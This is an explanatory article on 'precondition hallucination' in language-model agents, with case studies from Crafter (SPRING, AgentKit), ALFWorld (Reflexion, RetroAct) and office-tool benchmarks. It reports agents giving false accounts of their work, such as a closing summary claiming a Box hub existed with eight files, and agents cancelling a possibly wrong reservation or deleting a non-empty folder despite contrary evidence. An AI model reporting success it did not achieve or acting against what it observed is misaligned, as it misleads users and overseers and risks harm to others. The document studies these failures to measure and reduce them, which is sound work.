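# Precondition hallucination in language-model agents: claiming that an action's requirements are met when the observed state says otherwise

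## Preconditions, observed state and the errors an agent can make about them

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model picks actions one after another in an environment such as a game, a simulated kitchen, a file system or a company calendar. Most actions work only if certain conditions, called preconditions, are met. For example, a command can delete a file only if the file exists, and a game character can chop only while holding an axe. Precondition hallucination occurs when an agent states or assumes that a precondition is met even though what the agent has already observed shows that it is not.

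Three other errors resemble precondition hallucination. An agent may be wrong about what an action requires, may guess about a part of the state it never observed, or may correctly note that a requirement is unmet and act anyway. All four errors can make an action fail in the same way, and published counts often combine them, but a remedy for one may not help with another.

An example from Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which the player gathers materials and builds tools, shows how they differ. The recipe list in *CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of research tools for the game, requires one piece of wood and a nearby table to make a wooden pickaxe. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark in which language models play games, gives its agents a similar rule in the action's description: "craft a wood pickaxe with a nearby table and wood in inventory".

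### The agent loop

The agent starts with an instruction ("make a wooden pickaxe") and a first observation, which in a text version of the game might report no wood and a tree to the north. The model writes a thought, for instance that it should collect wood first, and then issues an action. The environment carries out the action and returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or the agent reaches its step limit. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced this mixing of written thoughts with actions and observations, and an agent that works this way is called a ReAct agent. One attempt at a task is an episode or run, and the record of its steps is a trajectory.

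At step t the agent picks its next action from a context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), which holds everything it has observed and done so far. Yao and colleagues add sentences of ordinary language, called thoughts, to the list of possible actions. A thought joins the context but does not change the environment, so no observation follows it. If the model writes "I now have wood" when the inventory shows zero, the environment returns nothing to correct the sentence. The sentence and the inventory both stay in the context from which the model picks its later actions.

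Agents that don't write out their thoughts can still have this problem. In an example from Yao and colleagues, set in the text-based household game ALFWorld, an agent that writes only actions fails to register that a sink basin holds no pepper shaker and keeps issuing hallucinated actions. Without written thoughts, a reader has to infer the false premise from the actions the agent attempts.

The agent also sees only part of its environment. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the agent's loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting under uncertainty. The environment has a true state s, which the agent never sees directly. The agent receives observations o, each a partial view of s, and maintains a belief state b, its working picture of the environment. It forms a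 plan from b and the goal, then turns the plan into an action. The environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. The agent perceives part of the result and updates its memory, then b. In Crafter, for example, the player sees only the part of the map around the character, so a table from earlier in the run may have dropped out of view.

The new belief state depends on the old one as well as on the latest observation, so a mistake in b can survive a step even when that step's observation is complete and correct.

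### When an action is applicable

Classical planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions from formal rules, has an exact definition of a precondition. In its notation the pickaxe looks roughly like this:

```
make_wood_pickaxe
  pre:  wood ≥ 1, table nearby
  eff:  wood falls by 1, wooden pickaxes rise by 1
```

An action a is applicable in a state s when every condition in pre(a) holds in s. If any condition fails, the result of the action is undefined (Nau, 2025, *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, lecture slides). A running game must still produce some result. Often it changes nothing and returns either no error or an uninformative one, which is called a silent failure.

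The classical definition assumes full observability, meaning that the planner knows the state s and can check each condition against it. Nau points out that most real environments violate such assumptions, using a delivery robot as an example. A navigation error may take the robot to the wrong room, the robot may not know where an object is, or somebody else may put an object on it, so that picking up another is no longer applicable. In each case the definition of applicability still holds, but the robot's information about s is wrong or incomplete.

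A planner has the state s itself, while a language-model agent has only evidence about it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines what that evidence supports. Let σ be the set of all states that could have produced what the agent has observed, and let φ be the set of states in which some claim is true. The evidence entails the claim if all of σ lies inside φ, refutes it if σ and φ have no state in common, and otherwise leaves it open. If the inventory reads zero wood, the agent has no wood in any state in σ, so the evidence refutes the claim "I have wood". If the observation lists the inventory but not the surroundings, some states in σ contain a nearby table and some do not, so the claim that a table is nearby is open.

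*OntoAct* (2026), an agent design that checks proposed actions against a formal model of the world, sorts action conditions into satisfied, contradicted and unknown. A condition with a missing reading counts as unknown. Claiming that a condition is met is precondition hallucination if the condition is contradicted, and guessing if it is unknown.

### Five errors with one pickaxe

The table sets out five ways in which the attempt to make a pickaxe can go wrong.

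| Error | What the agent has observed | What the agent writes or does |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition hallucination | No wood in the inventory, a table nearby | Writes that it has wood and can start crafting |
| Unsupported assumption | One piece of wood, no information about the surroundings | Takes it for granted that a table is nearby |
| Rule error | One piece of wood, no table nearby | Writes that wood alone is enough |
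| Knowing violation | No wood in the inventory, a table nearby | Writes that it has no wood, then tries to craft |
| Faulty observation | An inventory display that wrongly reports one piece of wood, a table nearby | Writes that it has wood and tries to craft |

In the strict sense, precondition hallucination occurs only when the agent's claim contradicts what it observed. If the display is faulty, the agent reasons properly from what it sees, and the fault is in the environment or its interface. An agent that gets an action's rule wrong may still describe the state perfectly.

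Zhao and colleagues measured how the evidence about a precondition affects whether agents act. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The precondition is that exactly one reservation matches the name; otherwise the agent may cancel another person's flight. The researchers ran 36 agents on 16 tasks of this type, all based on models older than the newest Claude and GPT releases. When only one record existed, the agents acted in 80 percent of runs. When two existed but the search returned only the first, the result left open whether there was another, and the agents acted in 79 percent. When the search returned one record and a total count of two, the count showed that the precondition was not met, but the agents still acted in 54 percent. When the search returned both records, they acted in 20 percent.

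A good share of those 54 percent look like knowing violations rather than plain hallucination, since most of the agents could report the count correctly in a separate question and many cited it in their reasoning. The newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, opened the second record every time the search counted it, and then never acted. But when the search returned only the first match, with no sign that there were others, they acted in 93 to 100 percent of runs. A note that other records might also match reduced this to between 3 and 14 percent, while the older agents stayed at 79 percent.

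The silent search is a borderline case. It had the same description as a search that lists every match, so an agent that trusted the description had reason to think it had seen everything. The claim was strictly open under σ but looked settled to the agent, so Zhao and colleagues treat this condition as a test of the interface more than of the agent.

False claims can also come from the user. In a second set of tasks, the user might ask the agent to delete a folder and say that it was empty when the folder's record showed one item. The 27 agents that reliably acted when the claim was true acted on the false claim 28 percent of the time on average. The scoring used the log of tool calls, which shows that an agent deleted the folder but not whether it overlooked the item or saw it and deleted the folder anyway.

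### Telling the errors apart in a recorded run

To classify a failed attempt to craft the pickaxe, a reader needs everything the environment had shown the agent up to that step, the text the agent wrote, the true state from the game's log, and the game's actual rule. If the log and the display disagree, the observation was faulty. If the agent's text gives the wrong recipe, the agent made a rule error. If the display and the recipe are both correct, the reader compares the agent's claim with the observations. A claim they contradict is a precondition hallucination, and a claim they neither confirm nor contradict is an unsupported assumption. If the agent correctly wrote that a requirement was unmet and tried to craft the pickaxe anyway, the error is a knowing violation.

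In real trajectories, the observations may not directly contradict a false claim. Suppose the inventory showed one piece of wood, the agent used it to make a sword, and no new inventory has appeared since. No observation shows zero wood, so only someone who knows that a sword takes one piece can refute the claim "I have wood". This makes it difficult to tell whether the agent is wrong about the state or about the rule. An attempted action with no accompanying text is even weaker evidence of a false belief. The agent may be trying to craft just to find out whether the table is close enough, which is a reasonable test when a failed attempt uses only one step.

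Some researchers define hallucination without considering what the agent was shown. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents, which edit and run software through tool calls. It uses φ(a) for the set of conditions that an action a implicitly assumes, and counts the call as hallucinated if any of them is false in the actual environment. A typical case is a program that imports "env" from a module that offers only "Env". The call counts as hallucinated whether or not the agent had read the module.

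By this definition the error is common. In 4,398 recorded runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, Shan and colleagues confirmed 9,595 hallucinated calls among 120,801, and 43.9 percent of the runs contained at least one. Wrong assumptions about files and directories made up 43 percent of the hallucinated calls, and those about Python modules and names another 42 percent. A further 13 percent broke the required format of the tool call, which is closer to a rule error. These figures do not show how many of the calls contradicted something the agent had already observed. The information needed to count them exists, since two of the researchers inspected the exact workspace and the full history for each candidate.

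Saying that an agent "believes" it has wood is shorthand for saying that it writes that it has wood, or acts in ways that make sense only if it does. Several processes inside the model could produce the same false statement. The model may represent the inventory wrongly, or it may repeat a line from its earlier plan regardless of how it represents the inventory. Nor does a false statement prove deception, which would require evidence that the model represented the truth and produced the falsehood in order to mislead someone. Shan and colleagues avoid this problem by judging tool calls and their arguments rather than the model's internal reasoning.

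### The false positive rate

The natural measure of the error is the false positive rate. A false positive here is a precondition that the agent judges met although it is unmet, and the rate is

false positive rate = (unmet preconditions judged met) / (all unmet preconditions).

Accuracy depends heavily on how often "met" is the right answer. In an invented example, an agent checks 100 preconditions, of which 60 are met and 40 are not. It wrongly calls 6 of the unmet ones met and gets everything else right, so its accuracy is 94 percent and its false positive rate is 6/40, or 15 percent. If only 10 of the 100 preconditions had been unmet and the agent had called 6 of those met, its accuracy would still be 94 percent, but its false positive rate would be 60 percent.

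If an agent has a 15 percent chance of a false positive at each unmet precondition, and the errors are independent, it has only about a one in five chance of encountering ten in a run without a false positive. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a false claim in the context can make the next one more likely.

The false positive rate needs to be read alongside the false negative rate, which is the share of met preconditions that the agent judges unmet. An agent that declares every precondition unmet never completes a task such as making a pickaxe, yet its false positive rate is zero. Its false negative rate is 100%.

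The plain rate also does not separate hallucination from guesswork. Suppose that in the invented example the agent's observations showed that 30 of the 40 unmet preconditions were unmet and left the other 10 open. If 2 of the 6 errors fell among the 30 and 4 among the 10, the rate of precondition hallucination in the strict sense would be 2/30, about 7 percent, and the rate of unsupported assumptions would be 4/10, or 40 percent. The agent would then mostly need to look around more, and reading its inventory better would help little.

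"False positive" has other uses in this literature. Yao and colleagues, for example, use it for a correct final answer that rests on hallucinated reasoning or facts.

### How existing taxonomies divide the ground

The survey by Lin and colleagues sorts agent hallucinations by the stage at which they arise: reasoning, execution, perception, memorization and communication between agents. Under execution, it lists "lack of solvability awareness", where an agent wrongly assumes that it can carry out its plan under existing conditions. This is the survey's closest match to precondition hallucination, but the survey ties solvability mainly to whether a suitable tool exists and whether the plan is clear and complete. Overlooking an empty inventory fits the general description but involves neither factor.

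In the survey's scheme, a pickaxe error caused by an outdated memory of wood belongs to memorization, and one caused by a broken sensor belongs to perception. The survey therefore counts as hallucination a case that the strict sense excludes. Sorting errors by stage is useful to an engineer who can inspect a separate memory module, but it is harder to do from a transcript, where a single model output may combine reading, remembering and planning.

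*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) comes closer to the distinctions above. Its benchmark has agents carry out 224 office tasks in replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, and its list of 31 error types separates cases that many studies merge. In a state hallucination, the agent invents a state. In an assumption error, it guesses without checking, and in a state-tracking error, it forgets what it did or saw. A reasoning-action mismatch is an action that contradicts the agent's stated reasoning. Inventing and forgetting can look identical in a transcript, since either can lead an agent to write "I have wood" right after an inventory that shows zero.

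The published totals don't give a rate of precondition hallucination, because they combine several kinds of error. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, labelled the runs of nine agents with the help of a high-scoring run on the same task, and Pysklo and colleagues then merged the labels into six groups. The "hallucination" group, which appeared in 36.8 percent of 3,955 runs, includes invented states, false claims of success and imaginary tool capabilities. The "reasoning failures" group, which appeared in 53.6 percent, includes assumption errors, state-tracking errors and mismatches.

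Individual traces show these errors more clearly. In a Slack task, Gemini 3 Flash opened a direct message and received the channel's identifier, but two steps later it used a different identifier and got an error that no such channel existed. In another run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a "hub", a shared collection of files in Box, and add evaluation results to it. Without the documentation, it tried an unrelated feature and got back empty values, then ran another query that returned only a collection named "Favorites". It still wrote in its closing summary that the hub existed and held eight files. The same model completed the task when the documentation was in its prompt.

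In the Box run, the agent started out not knowing a rule and ended up making a false claim about the state. Across the benchmark, giving agents the relevant documentation lowered the share of runs with hallucinations by 21.2 percentage points. So although rule errors and false claims about the state are distinct by definition, they do not seem to occur independently.

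## Crafter: SPRING counts a sword that is not in the inventory

Crafter, the game in the pickaxe example, is also the setting of an early recorded case of precondition hallucination. In 2023, an agent called SPRING played it by having GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, answer nine written questions before every action. In a published trace of one run, GPT-4 counts a sword, then a table, then a pickaxe that the player does not have. Current language models are several generations newer, so the trace is better evidence of how the error arises than of how often a current agent makes it.

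### The game and its requirements

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft but simpler and faster, for research on agents that learn by trial and error. Every episode has a new map of 64 by 64 cells. The player sees only the nine by seven cells around the character, with the inventory underneath. The 17 actions include moving in four directions, interacting with whatever is in front of the character, sleeping, placing objects and making tools.

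Progress consists of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, eating a cow and making an iron sword, and many depend on others. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a furnace. The furnace requires stone, and collecting stone requires a wooden pickaxe. In *CrafterDojo*'s recipe list, a stone pickaxe takes one piece each of wood and stone near a table, and an iron pickaxe takes one piece each of wood, coal and iron near both a table and a furnace.

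The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, plus 0.1 for each health point it recovers and minus 0.1 for each one it loses. Its total reward is therefore close to the number of achievements unlocked. In Hafner's tests, human experts averaged a total reward of 14.3, and a random agent averaged 2.1.

Trying to make something without the materials fails silently, so the player can detect the failure only by checking whether the inventory and surroundings have changed.

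### Nine questions before every action

In *SPRING*, Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model could play Crafter from written instructions, without any training on the game. A language model picked out the paragraphs in the source text of Hafner's paper that would help a player, answered four questions about each (on useful facts, objects to seek or avoid, objectives and actions, each with its requirements) and removed duplicates. The resulting notes stayed the same throughout the game.

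A separate program turned each screen into text. It listed the nearest object of each kind with its distance and direction, the object directly in front of the player, and the contents of the inventory with their counts. GPT-4 then answered these questions, given here in shortened form:

1. What objects are in view, and what does each provide and require?
2. What was the last action?
3. For each object, are the requirements for interacting with it met?
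4. Did the last action succeed? If not, why?
5. What are the three most important sub-tasks?
6. What does the top sub-task require, and what should the player do first?
7. Which five actions should the player take, and what does each require?
8. For each of those actions, are the requirements met?
9. Which executable action is best?

The questions form a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows that never loop back. An arrow runs from one question to another when the second needs the first one's answer. Question 8, for example, needs the list of actions from question 7. The agent works through the graph in order and carries out the answer to question 9. For question v at step t, the calculation is

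```
answer(v, t) = LLM( notes, observation(t−1), observation(t),
                    answers at step t to the questions v depends on,
                    question v )
```

At each step, GPT-4 receives only the notes and the observations. Unlike a ReAct agent, SPRING discards its written answers at the end of each step, so a false statement at step 7 can't pass directly into step 8. If the same false statement appears at both steps, GPT-4 has produced it twice.

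### The sword

The trace opens just after the action make_wood_sword. The player faces grass, with a tree five steps away and a cow six steps away, and the inventory is empty. The action had no effect. The reward confirms this, since the step earned 0 and a first sword would have earned 1.

GPT-4 wrote in its answer to question 3 that the requirements for the cow were met because "you have crafted a wood sword to kill the cow", although the inventory had no sword. In its answer to question 8, it again wrote that the player had a wooden sword. It also wrote that the player was facing the tree, although the observation listed grass in front of the player.

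On question 4, GPT-4 wrote that it could not determine whether making the sword had succeeded, but that a successful attempt would normally leave a sword in the inventory. That is the right test, and the prompt showed an empty inventory, so GPT-4 should have answered that the action failed. Answers within a step can disagree in this way because the graph supplies each question with only the answers it depends on.

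At step 1, after a move north, the inventory was still empty. GPT-4 wrote that the player could interact with the tree because "your recent action was making a wood sword", and that the sword would also allow the player to interact with the cow. Later in the same step, it correctly judged that the player could not make a wooden sword because there was no wood in the inventory and no table nearby, but it did not relate this to its earlier claim about the sword.

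At step 2, after a move east, GPT-4 no longer claimed that the player had a sword. It wrote that the player had nothing in the inventory and therefore lacked one. By then the two observations in the prompt recorded only the moves north and east, and no longer included the attempt to make a sword. Steps 3 and 4 contain no false claim about a tool either.

The timing suggests that GPT-4 read the line "You took action make_wood_sword" as evidence that it had a sword. The line records an attempt, but a reader could easily mistake it for a success. A few steps of one run can't prove this explanation, and parts of the later trace count against it.

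Counting the nonexistent sword did no harm, because the agent walked towards the tree at both steps, which was the right action with an empty inventory.

### Wrong rules in the same steps

GPT-4 also got the rules wrong. At steps 1 and 2, in its answer to question 1, it listed a wooden pickaxe as a requirement for collecting wood from a tree, which takes no tool in Crafter. It dropped this requirement at step 3. At step 4 it was correct about the tree but listed a weapon as a requirement for the cow, which the player can kill by hand.

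At step 2, therefore, GPT-4 correctly observed that the player had no pickaxe, but it got the rule wrong when it concluded that the player couldn't cut the tree without one. An agent that held to this rule would never get started, since making a wooden pickaxe takes wood. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this loop as its example of a deadlock that a game's designer must rule out. GPT-4 escaped the loop by contradicting itself. Elsewhere in step 2 it suggested chopping the tree with bare hands, and at step 4 the agent did so and got its first wood.

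Some of the confusion may come from SPRING's notes, which required the player to "have necessary tool" for any interaction without specifying the tool. GPT-4 also seems to have drawn on general knowledge of Minecraft. It wrote that cows provide leather and that an axe makes chopping more efficient, but Hafner's description of Crafter includes neither leather nor axes.

Tang and colleagues built Mars to test how well agents cope when such background knowledge is wrong. Mars is a version of Crafter with altered rules, so mining stone might yield diamonds and a table might require two diamonds. They tested several agents based on a January 2024 version of GPT-4 and others trained by reinforcement learning. All the baseline methods did worse in Mars than in ordinary Crafter.

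The SPRING trace also contains unsupported assumptions. At step 4, GPT-4 marked the ground to the south as "unknown" because the observation did not describe it. One step later, it declared the ground to the north clear because the observation mentioned no obstacle there. The ground was clear, but GPT-4 could not have inferred this from the observation, which listed only the nearest object of each kind.

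### A table and a pickaxe that were never made

A more damaging series of false claims began at step 6, when SPRING chose to place a table while the player had one piece of wood. Its notes required "wood in inventory" without giving an amount, so one piece met the requirement as written. A table takes more than one piece, so the action had no effect.

At step 7, the observation still showed grass in front of the player, no table and one piece of wood. GPT-4 wrote that the player had placed a table and could now craft a pickaxe. It answered question 4 by saying that the placement appeared to have succeeded, because the observation mentioned no failure and the inventory showed "a deduction of wood". But the prompt listed one piece of wood both before and after the attempt.

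This is precondition hallucination in the strict sense. Crafter puts a new table in front of the player. When SPRING actually placed one, at step 14, the observation read "You face table at your front".

SPRING next tried to make a pickaxe, which failed for lack of a table. At step 8, GPT-4 wrote that the pickaxe was in the inventory, reasoning that crafting must have succeeded because the player had wood and was near a table. In planning terms, it applied the effect of an action whose precondition was false. The inventory would have shown whether crafting had succeeded, and it still contained only one piece of wood.

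The table below follows the claim from there. The second column gives the actions recorded in the two observations that GPT-4 could see.

| Step | Actions in the prompt | Inventory | Answer to question 3 | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | move north, place table | 1 wood | Table placed | Make pickaxe |
| 8 | place table, make pickaxe | 1 wood | Has a pickaxe | Move east |
| 9 | make pickaxe, move east | 1 wood | Has a pickaxe | Move east |
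| 10 | move east, move east | 1 wood | No pickaxe | Cut tree |
| 11 | move east, cut tree | 2 wood | Has a pickaxe | Move east |
| 12 | cut tree, move east | 2 wood | Has a pickaxe | Move east |
| 13 | move east, move east | 2 wood | Has a pickaxe | Place table |
| 14 | move east, place table | Empty | No pickaxe | Move north |
| 17 | move north, cut tree | 1 wood | Has a pickaxe | Move south |

Steps 9 and 10 come close to a controlled comparison. At both, the player stood in front of the same tree with one piece of wood, and the current observations differ only in that step 10 no longer lists a cow. At step 9, with the failed crafting attempt still in the prompt, GPT-4 treated the player as having a pickaxe, made collecting stone its priority and sent the player east into the tree. At step 10, the attempt was no longer in the prompt, and GPT-4 found no pickaxe, made wood its priority and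 cut the tree. The extra piece of wood made it possible to place a table later.

The two-observation window explains the sword and, up to this point, the pickaxe. It does not explain why GPT-4 counted the pickaxe again at steps 11, 12, 13 and 17, when the prompt showed no crafting attempt. The prompt showed the same two actions at steps 10 and 13, yet GPT-4 gave opposite answers. GPT-4 could not have been repeating its earlier answers, because it never received them.

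GPT-4 may have inferred the tool from its notes. The claims at steps 11 and 17 each came right after the player had cut a tree, which could imply a tool if GPT-4 assumed that cutting trees requires one. But the player had also cut a tree just before step 5, and there GPT-4 correctly found no pickaxe. Randomness in the model's output could also explain the pattern. Finding the cause would require rerunning the same steps many times, with and without the line that records the attempt.

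SPRING got its real pickaxe at step 21. At nine of the 21 earlier steps (0 to 20), GPT-4 described the player as having a nonexistent sword, table or pickaxe. This count comes from a single example selected for the paper, so it is not an error rate for SPRING.

Not every false claim led to a wasted action. At steps 11, 12, 13 and 17, GPT-4 counted a pickaxe in question 3 but found it missing in question 8, where it had to check the requirements of particular actions. The agent picks its action from the list checked in question 8, so a correct answer matters most there. At step 7, GPT-4 answered both questions incorrectly, and the agent wasted an action.

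GPT-4 also made the opposite mistake, a false negative about whether a table existed. At step 18 it wrote that the player had not yet placed one, although the observation listed a table two steps to the south-east.

### How much wood a table costs

Hafner's paper does not give the amount of wood needed to place a table, but the trace shows it. The placement at step 6 failed when the player faced grass with one piece of wood. It succeeded at step 13, when the player again faced grass but had two pieces, and the inventory was empty afterwards. A table therefore takes two pieces of wood. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same requirement for a similar but larger game, with additions such as fire trees and ice shrubs.

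The incomplete notes matter for classifying the errors. SPRING applied them correctly at step 6, but the gap in them led to a silent failure. GPT-4 then misread the state, which led to another failed action. A reader who saw only the failed attempt to make a pickaxe might blame the pickaxe recipe, which SPRING had right.

### What happened when researchers removed parts of SPRING

Wu and colleagues also tested versions of SPRING with parts removed or replaced, running each one five times.

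| Version | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Full method | 12.3 ± 0.7 |
| Notes without the rule that a wooden pickaxe needs a table | 9.4 ± 1.8 |
| Notes on actions and their requirements only | 8.2 ± 0.2 |
| A general "think step-by-step" prompt instead of the nine questions | 7.3 ± 4.4 |
| The nine questions as a plain list | 4.3 ± 3.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo instead of GPT-4 | 3.3 ± 2.9 |
| Only the final question | 2.4 ± 1.3 |
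| No notes | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

The plain list kept the notes and all nine questions but dropped the graph, so GPT-4 saw every earlier question and answer instead of only the relevant ones. Wu and colleagues observed that it might recognize early on that it needed a wooden pickaxe to mine the stone ahead, then forget this when choosing an action. The model could forget a requirement this way, within a single step, without claiming to own a pickaxe. Results varied widely between runs, so five runs only roughly show how much the graph helped.

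Removing the table rule deliberately introduced an error into the rules. The wooden pickaxe is required for 11 later achievements, so the error could have severely hurt performance, but the reward fell by only about a quarter. The agent tried to make the pickaxe without a table and failed, then tried to make a sword. After more failures, it worked out that it needed a table.

An agent can correct a wrong rule in this way only if it notices that its action has failed. At step 8 of the trace, GPT-4 had the pickaxe recipe right but mistook the failed attempt for a success, so it had no reason to try anything else. A false claim about the state can therefore keep an agent from using the feedback that would have corrected its rules.

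Without any notes, the agent did worse than one acting at random. This fits the researchers' view that GPT-4's training data did not include Crafter, because the data was collected before the game came out.

The tests measured reward and did not count false claims, and all versions kept the two-observation window, so they don't show whether a longer window would have led to fewer claims about tools the agent didn't have. They do show that an agent can earn a high reward despite such errors. SPRING's reward of 12.3 was slightly above the 11.7 of DreamerV3, which learned from a million steps of play, and about twice the 6.0 of ELLM (2023), which uses a language model to guide the exploration of an agent that trains for five million steps. A false claim does little harm in Crafter because a player can try again after a failed action, usually losing only one step.

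### AgentKit: comparing the expected change with the actual one

Several of the same researchers returned to the game a year later. Wu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *AgentKit*, describe a tool for building agents out of linked prompts, and they used it to make a new Crafter agent. SPRING had asked directly whether the last action succeeded. The new agent breaks this question into parts:

1. It lists every change in the observation, the player's status and the inventory since the previous step, with exact numbers.
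2. It works out what change the last action should have produced.
3. It decides from the two whether the action succeeded.
4. If the action failed, it looks for the cause in the surroundings, the inventory, the manual and a list of facts it doesn't yet know.

In an example run, this agent made the same mistake as SPRING and tried to place a table with one piece of wood. When the table did not appear, it identified too little wood as the cause. By step 11, it had gathered more, placed the table and recorded that a table requires two pieces in its knowledge base, a list of rules it keeps throughout the game. SPRING's prompt at step 7 contained the evidence of its failure, but nothing made GPT-4 compare the two wood counts before it answered.

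The new agent averaged a reward of 12.8 over three runs, using a mix of GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo. It differs from SPRING in many other ways, such as reviewing the previous 25 steps, setting itself goals with explicit completion criteria and building a library of skills. The result therefore doesn't show how much the comparison of expected and actual changes contributed.

Wu, Fan and colleagues also ran SPRING with GPT-4-turbo, a cheaper model that follows instructions more closely. SPRING's reward was 7.1, compared with 12.3 with GPT-4. They suggest that a more consistent model is more likely to get stuck when its manual is inaccurate, and they also found GPT-4-turbo worse at spatial reasoning. They think SPRING relied on randomness to get past unexpected situations. The trace supports this, because GPT-4 never worked out that a table requires two pieces of wood, and SPRING placed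 the table only because it had happened to collect a second piece.

The knowledge base could also preserve errors. The prompts told the agent to store only precise facts that it had not guessed, but the agent still listed a stone pickaxe as requiring three stones instead of one. An agent that relies on this entry will judge the requirement unmet when it has one or two stones, and will keep mining unnecessarily. This is a false negative, whereas SPRING's missing information about the materials needed for a table led to a false positive. The stored error is also more persistent, because it remains available at every later step until the agent corrects it, while GPT-4 had to produce SPRING's imaginary pickaxe again at each step.

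## ALFWorld: agents that believe they are holding an object

Crafter displays the inventory at every step, and GPT-4 still miscounted it. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the agent instead has to work out what it is holding from the replies to its commands. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) found in *Reflexion* that a common error in failed runs was the agent thinking it had an item that it did not have. The agent then acted on this belief for many steps and could not trace the mistake.

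### One reply for every failure

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns the scenes of ALFRED, a collection of household tasks for simulated robots, into text games. The agent starts in the middle of a room with a list of the furniture and a task, such as putting a clean mug on a desk. It types commands like "take mug 1 from desk 1". Some tasks only involve moving one or two objects. In others the agent must examine an object under a lamp, or clean, heat or cool it before putting it somewhere. Later studies mostly use the same 134 test tasks, set in rooms not used in the training tasks.

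Formal planning rules govern each game. Yuan, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *RPMS*, an agent design for such environments, list preconditions that amount to the following:

| Action | What must hold first |
|---|---|
| Take an object | The agent is at the object's location, its hand is empty, and the container is open |
| Put an object somewhere | The agent is at the destination and holding the object |
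| Heat an object | The agent is at the microwave and holding the object |
| Open a container | The agent is at the container, and the container is closed |

When the agent takes a mug, the game confirms it: "You pick up the mug 1 from the desk 1." When a command fails or changes nothing, the reply is "Nothing happens". Most text games distinguish a command they cannot parse from an impossible action. ALFWorld has only this one error message, as Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *TALES*, a collection of text games for testing language models. The original version also had images, which made up for the limited text.

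ALFWorld confirms every successful action, so an agent that tries to take a mug and gets the reply "Nothing happens" has not picked it up. If the agent then writes that it has the mug, that is precondition hallucination in the strict sense. The reply doesn't indicate why the action failed. The agent may be in the wrong place or already holding something, the drawer may be closed, the mug may be elsewhere, or the command may contain a typo.

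Shridhar and colleagues saw the effect in BUTLER, the agent they trained. An agent that always picks its most likely command tends to repeat a failed one, because the game's reply gives it no new information. They had BUTLER generate alternative commands after each failure. *Multi²* (2026) notes that the game can also list the commands that are currently possible. With that list, an agent standing at a desk could tell that it is not holding the mug, because there would be no command to put the mug down. Without the list, the agent has to remember which of its commands succeeded.

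### Reflexion: stop, write down what went wrong, start again

Reflexion gives an agent repeated attempts at the same task, called trials, and has it write notes in between. On ALFWorld it worked as follows:

1. A ReAct agent running on GPT-3 attempts the task, with two worked examples in its prompt.
2. A fixed rule interrupts the attempt if the same action has received the same response for more than three cycles, or if the agent has taken more than 30 actions.
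3. The model reads the record of the failed attempt and writes a reflection on its mistake and on what to do differently.
4. The environment resets, and the agent starts again with its last three reflections in the prompt.

The comparison agent had the same interruptions and resets but wrote no reflections, so extra attempts alone can't explain a difference between the two.

With reflections, the agent improved over 12 consecutive trials and solved 130 of the 134 tasks. ReAct alone stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials, with what Shinn and colleagues call a hallucination rate of 22 percent. They report that reflection eliminated almost all cases in which the agent wrongly believed it was holding an object.

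The interruption rule detects repetition and length, not false possession. An agent that wrongly thinks it is holding a mug can move from desk to shelf to table as if carrying it, without repeating an action, until it runs out of actions. A careful search through a room with many drawers can also exceed 30 actions without any false claim. When the rule interrupts a run, the model still has to find the mistake in the record on its own.

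The 22 percent figure is also coarse, because it comes from sorting whole runs by their reason for failure. A run with one false claim counts the same as a run with ten, and a run that succeeds despite a false claim does not count at all. Converting the figure to a false positive rate would require knowing how many unmet preconditions the agent faced. If it is a share of all 134 tasks, it represents about 29 tasks. Reflexion finished 22 percentage points above the baseline, so those tasks would make up nearly all of the baseline's remaining failures.

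### A lamp on the wrong desk

One published run shows how reflection can help without finding the error. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. After searching the drawers, it went to desk 1, which held both a mug and a lamp, and picked up the mug. It then planned to look for a lamp, starting with desk 1. Since it was already there, the game returned "Nothing happens".

The agent moved to desk 2, where the game listed an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils. The agent wrote that it had found a desk lamp there, then tried twice to use it and failed. The list included no lamp, and the one the agent had seen was on the other desk.

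In its reflection, the agent blamed the order of its steps and wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first and then the mug. It also noted that the lamp was on desk 1. In the second trial it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and then turned on the lamp, which was the order it had just called wrong. Its diagnosis was mistaken, and it succeeded because it remembered where the lamp was.

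Shinn and colleagues present this run as an example of inefficient planning, but it also contains a plainly false claim about what was on the desk. Their categories evidently overlap, which is another reason to treat the 22 percent figure as approximate.

The fix in this run also depended heavily on the reset. Every object returned to its starting place, so a note about where the lamp stood was still accurate. An assistant that has misplaced files or told a customer that a parcel is on its way can't undo what happened and try again with better notes. Even in simulation, the method doesn't always help. On WebShop, an online shopping environment, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent showed no improvement.

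### RetroAct: "imaginary objects" in a trained agent

Reflexion left the model unchanged. RetroAct, introduced in *Improving Retrospective Language Agents via Joint Policy Gradient Optimization* (Feng, Lan and colleagues, 2025), trains two small models to do Reflexion's two jobs. The planner acts, and the reflector comments on failed attempts. Both learned first from examples produced by a larger model, Mixtral-8x7b, and then from their own trials.

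The planner's reward was success at the task. The reflector's reward after trial k was

reflector reward = R(k+1) − R(k),

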